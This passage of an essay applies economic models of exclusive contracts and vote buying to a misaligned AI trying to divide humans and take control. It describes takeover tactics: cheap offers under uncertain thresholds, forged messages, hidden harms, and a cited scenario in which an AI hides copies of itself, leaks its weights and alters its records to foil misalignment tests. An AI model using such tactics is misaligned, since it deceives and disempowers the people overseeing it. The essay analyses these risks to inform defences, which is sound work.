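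Nobody appears to have applied the models of exclusive contracts or vote buying to an AI buyer. Contract theorists do write about AI, but as the party that gets paid. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, list AI agents among the newer uses of payment by results. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) studies how a user could pay an AI service so that it has a reason to choose a better but costlier language model when the user can't see which one it uses. The claims below about an AI buyer are therefore mostly inference, and the dollar figures are invented, as before.

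### Who thinks an AI could divide its opponents

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) suggests that an AI with only a modest advantage could win in a similar way to the Spanish in Mexico, by advising one group of humans against another and gradually becoming the real ruler. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took over the whole region.

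Kokotajlo, who isn't a historian, grants that these cases prove nothing about AI. They also only partly fit the buyer models. The people of Tlaxcala were already thinking about rebelling when Cortés allied with them, so they had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated, whereas a customer that signs a penny contract gains only the penny. The history is better evidence that a newcomer can exploit existing conflicts, and that people sometimes trust promises the newcomer will break.

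*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project in early 2026, comes closer to a buyer making separate offers. The US government shuts down a misaligned AI called Agent-4, which has already hidden copies of itself elsewhere. Agent-4 then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, offers them technological and military help, and warns each that the United States wants to dominate them. A country that refused would also have to worry about neighbors that accepted. Segal's analysis implies that anything that makes refusing worse helps the buyer.

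The closest formal model is in Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). Its adversary is a movement that favors replacing human workers with AI, and it fights an opposing movement in a series of battles rather than making offers. The opponents can unite, but each member has to bear part of the burden, and any member can veto the plan. The opponents' chance of winning depends on how many parts each side has and on s, the relative strength of the replacement movement.

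Suppose the replacement movement has 10 parts, and its opponents could merge their two parts into one. If s is 5, Park and Tegmark's simplest formula gives the opponents a 17 percent chance of winning if divided and 50 percent if united. If victory is worth $14 to one of the opponents' members, uniting is worth about $4.67 to that member. But a member who mistakenly believes that s is 20 would give even united opponents only a 0.05 percent chance. Uniting seems worth less than a penny to that member, who therefore vetoes it.

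Park and Tegmark call this "defeatism". It resembles the reasoning of a target that sells for a penny. An agreement to refuse can defeat the penny deal because it changes what the targets expect from one another. But defeatists think they would lose even if everyone cooperated, so they need better information about their opponent. The veto also makes this movement easy to divide, because an opponent needs to win over only one member, whereas a buyer that needs 51 of 100 signatures must win over 51 targets.

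As evidence, Park and Tegmark collect public statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage defeatism or complacency. They acknowledge that the statements don't prove any intention to divide people. Examples chosen to illustrate a model are also weak evidence of how well it predicts.

Some other models of conflict between humans and AI treat humanity as one party, which leaves out the problem of division. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the human population influences an AI by supplying resources such as labor and chips and by harming its interests. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other. People who can't coordinate may be able to do much less harm to an AI's interests than a united humanity could.

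People could also divide AIs, which is one reason to doubt that an AI would successfully divide people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses offering deals to misaligned AIs, partly to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones built later. Humans would then be the buyer, and they might need to make a deal with very few AIs, since one that revealed a joint plan could ruin it for the rest. But AIs might communicate with one another easily, and humans might be unwilling to offer them enough.

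An AI might also be able to take what it needs without buying it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. It argues that catastrophe isn't inevitable. The buyer models matter most for an AI that is too weak to take what it needs but has something people want.

### Promises from a buyer nobody can sue

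Ordered and conditional offers keep the price low only if the targets believe the buyer would pay large sums when necessary. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* points out that humans and AI may have no third party to enforce good behavior. An AI that gained control of a country could perhaps afford to compensate everyone afterwards, but by then nobody could force it to.

Suppose a buyer needs 51 of 100 customers and promises to pay them after it succeeds. If each customer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of being paid, the buyer must promise $28 to make an offer worth $14. An honest buyer would then owe $1,428, more than the $1,000 it gains. It can afford an offer of that value only if customers think it is at least 71 percent likely to pay. A dishonest buyer can promise any amount, but customers have little reason to believe a promise that would cost the buyer more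 than it gains.

Distrust also weakens conditional offers. Dal Bó's developer promises each of three neighbors $14 for a decisive vote. If the neighbors think the developer is only 50 percent likely to pay, the developer has to promise $28. Two decisive votes would then cost $56, but the developer gains only $30 from the sale, so the neighbors should doubt the larger promise even more.

Automatic payment could solve this. A program could hold $28 of the buyer's money, pay $14 for each decisive vote, and return whatever was left. The neighbors would no longer have to trust the buyer, and the buyer would get its deposit back if all three voted yes. But the program would need a reliable record of who voted for what, so a secret ballot would defeat it. The AI would also need to control the money beforehand.

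The same problem arises when humans make promises to AIs. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that AI companies can't come close to guaranteeing how anyone will treat today's models in the long term, and that promising this could make human promises less credible. Humans can at least rely on courts and contracts, which an AI that plans to break the law can't easily use.

Peter Salib, quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, argues that agents without cooperative options can only act uncooperatively. This is a reason to let AIs make enforceable agreements. But enforceability could also make a harmful buyer's promises believable, so the law would have to enforce some deals and forbid others.

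### Harms too large to compensate

A misaligned AI could cause far more harm than it could compensate people for in advance. Suppose each of 100 customers would lose $1,000 instead of $14, while the buyer still gains $10 per customer and needs 51 signatures. Fully compensating 51 customers would cost the buyer $51,000 for a gain of $1,000, so no sensible customer would believe a threat or promise to spend that much.

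Approaching the customers in order wouldn't help this buyer either. In the formula for ordered contracts, the number of signatures it must buy at full price stays at 51 no matter how many refusals it can absorb. With 1,000 customers and the same 51 percent rule, the number falls to zero, but only after more than 70 steps. The first customer would have to work through all those hypothetical refusals and trust everyone else to do the same.

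The penny deal still works, however, because when each customer is sure that enough others will sign, its price doesn't depend on the size of the loss. So when the harm is very large, a hundred informed customers who can talk to each other are much safer than in the $14 example, but customers who decide separately may be just as cheap to buy.

### When nobody knows how many are enough

Legislators know how many votes a bill needs, but possibly nobody knows how many officials, companies or data centers an AI would need to get its way. This uncertainty can help the buyer a lot, even if the targets can talk to each other and the buyer makes everyone the same simple offer.

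Suppose 100 targets can each help an AI or refuse. If the AI succeeds, every target loses $14, whether or not it helped. As in a vote, helping has no other cost. The AI is equally likely to need any number of helpers from 1 to 100, so each helper raises its chance of success by one percentage point. This costs the helper 14 cents on average, so a payment of 15 cents makes helping the better choice whatever the others do. All 100 therefore help, and the AI is certain to succeed, paying $15 in total for an outcome that costs the targets $1,400.

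The targets can agree to refuse, but each would still gain a cent on average by breaking the agreement. The agreement could have held if the threshold were known to be 51, because each refuser's answer would have been decisive. With an uncertain threshold, every target has only a small chance of being decisive. In this example, the AI pays about as much in total as one target loses, however large the group is.

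The AI has to pay more when the targets know more about the threshold. If they knew that it needed between 46 and 55 helpers, with each number equally likely, an additional helper could raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. The AI would then have to offer each target a little over $1.40, or about $140 in total, to make helping the better choice in every case. With exclusive contracts, uncertainty about the threshold doesn't make coordinated targets cheaper to buy, because a customer who signs loses $14 whether or not the buyer succeeds.

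These calculations assume that each target cares only about their own loss. A target who also counted the harm to the other 99 would refuse 15 cents, because helping costs the whole group $14 on average.

### Many private offers at once

An AI could negotiate with every target at once and adapt each offer to the recipient. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found that private offers can make it harder to divide and conquer the targets. Keeping offers private doesn't weaken conditional ones, however.

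An AI buyer's speed is of limited use when it makes offers one at a time, because it still has to wait for each person to answer. Collecting 94 signatures takes almost two years if each target takes a week to decide. Short deadlines would speed this up, but a group could require a minimum time for considering any offer. If the AI isn't already doing harm, this delay is valuable in itself.

An AI buyer's speed is a bigger advantage while the targets are still forming a pact, so they would benefit from drafting one before any offer arrives.

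People may also respond differently when they know an AI is making the offers. In Landeo and Spier's study, customers who could talk to each other resisted a computer seller more than a human one. An AI that could answer questions or work through a trusted person might meet less resistance.

### When targets can't trust what they hear

An AI might also interfere with the targets' communication, for example by impersonating some of them. How much this helps depends on the payment and on what the targets are selling. A customer offered $1 for a $14 loss under an exclusive contract will refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 7 percent chance that the buyer will fail, so the AI would have to destroy nearly all of the customer's trust in the others. If the offer is $7, moderate doubt about the others is enough to make the customer sign.

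Large votes are more vulnerable. Voters in a large body sell cheaply when they can't predict one another, so an AI could benefit by adding to their uncertainty. False messages to voters could therefore partly replace the conditional payments, without requiring anyone to believe the AI's promises.

In Cason and Mui's one-round groups, joint resistance depended heavily on the signal from the responder whom the leader was paying, so blocking or forging even one message could matter in a small group. Colleagues who know one another can meet in person to check what they have agreed, but thousands of voters would need a trustworthy way to verify messages.

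### Targets who don't recognize the buyer or the harm

In most of the models, targets know who is making the offer and what they stand to lose. An AI could act through a company or a person and present the deal as harmless. If each of the 100 customers thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing $14, each will see $1.40 as full compensation. The buyer can then get 51 signatures for $71.40 instead of $714. Even if it needs everyone's consent, it pays $140 and gains $1,000.

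Neither discussion nor a veto corrects a mistake that every member of a group shares. Raising the voting threshold protects the group only if enough members recognize what they are being asked to approve. When a deal looks harmless, investigating the buyer may therefore help more than changing the voting rule.

AI Futures Project's scenario illustrates how hard this could be. Agent-4 and a rival AI test each other for misalignment, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on the rival, so human experts can't reach a clear conclusion. In China, another AI working with Agent-4 leads the experts to doubt the test results. People who asked Agent-4 or the AI in China whether to accept Agent-4's offer would be taking advice from the buyer or its ally.

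A more trustworthy AI could help the targets by finding people with similar interests, checking who has joined a pact, and explaining the likely effects of a complicated offer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that AIs with a better grasp of what people think could help them cooperate and resolve conflicts, but calls this ability "dual-use". An AI that understands why people distrust one another could use that knowledge to keep them from coordinating.

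### Laws and vetoes

Bribery laws can still deter officials when the buyer is an AI that no court can imprison, because the officials themselves face punishment. But these laws wouldn't cover many other deals, such as a company lawfully buying useful services or a government accepting new technology. Requiring disclosure of such deals might help people notice that many separate offers came from the same source. Publicity could also help the buyer, though, because targets are more likely to believe a plan to pay some of them and not others if it is public.

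A veto is useful when the AI depends on something only one supplier can provide, such as advanced chips. An informed supplier that expected a catastrophic loss would refuse any payment the AI could afford. But the veto disappears once another source exists. In the scenario, Agent-4 arranges for its weights (the numerical data needed to run it) to leak online. Any government with enough computing power can then run it, so no single government can stop the others.

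### A lawsuit over slowing down together

AI companies that might want to slow down face a similar problem even without a buyer. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors without doing much to reduce the danger.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in Northern California, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

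The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to what the complaint calls an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But a company has little reason to slow down alone if it expects its rivals to continue, so the companies might need an agreement.

The plaintiffs also don't object if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while Altman said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

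The lawsuit doesn't establish that the law forbids such coordination. Four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made an agreement. But if a court accepted the claim, companies could face liability for much less than a binding pact with penalties, perhaps even for public statements that they intend to act together. The risk of being sued could discourage useful conversations even if the companies eventually won.

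The plaintiffs' concern is also reasonable in principle. Companies could use safety as an excuse to compete less and leave customers with worse products. A waiver limited to specific safety measures, with a regulator present, would address some of this concern while letting the companies find out whether the others would slow down.

### Where the balance probably lies

An AI buyer's greatest advantages are probably that people may not recognize the harm and that nobody knows how much help it needs. It could exploit both without being especially fast. The targets' best protections are doubts about the AI's promises and its inability to compensate them for a very large loss, but these help only people who understand what is at stake and can talk to one another.

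The size of these effects is unknown. No experiment on exclusive contracts or vote buying appears to have used an AI that composes its own offers, or to have tested whether people believe its promises to pay for an answer that decides the outcome. Researchers could start with Landeo and Spier's design, replace the computer seller with such an AI, and vary whether the customers know the seller is an AI.
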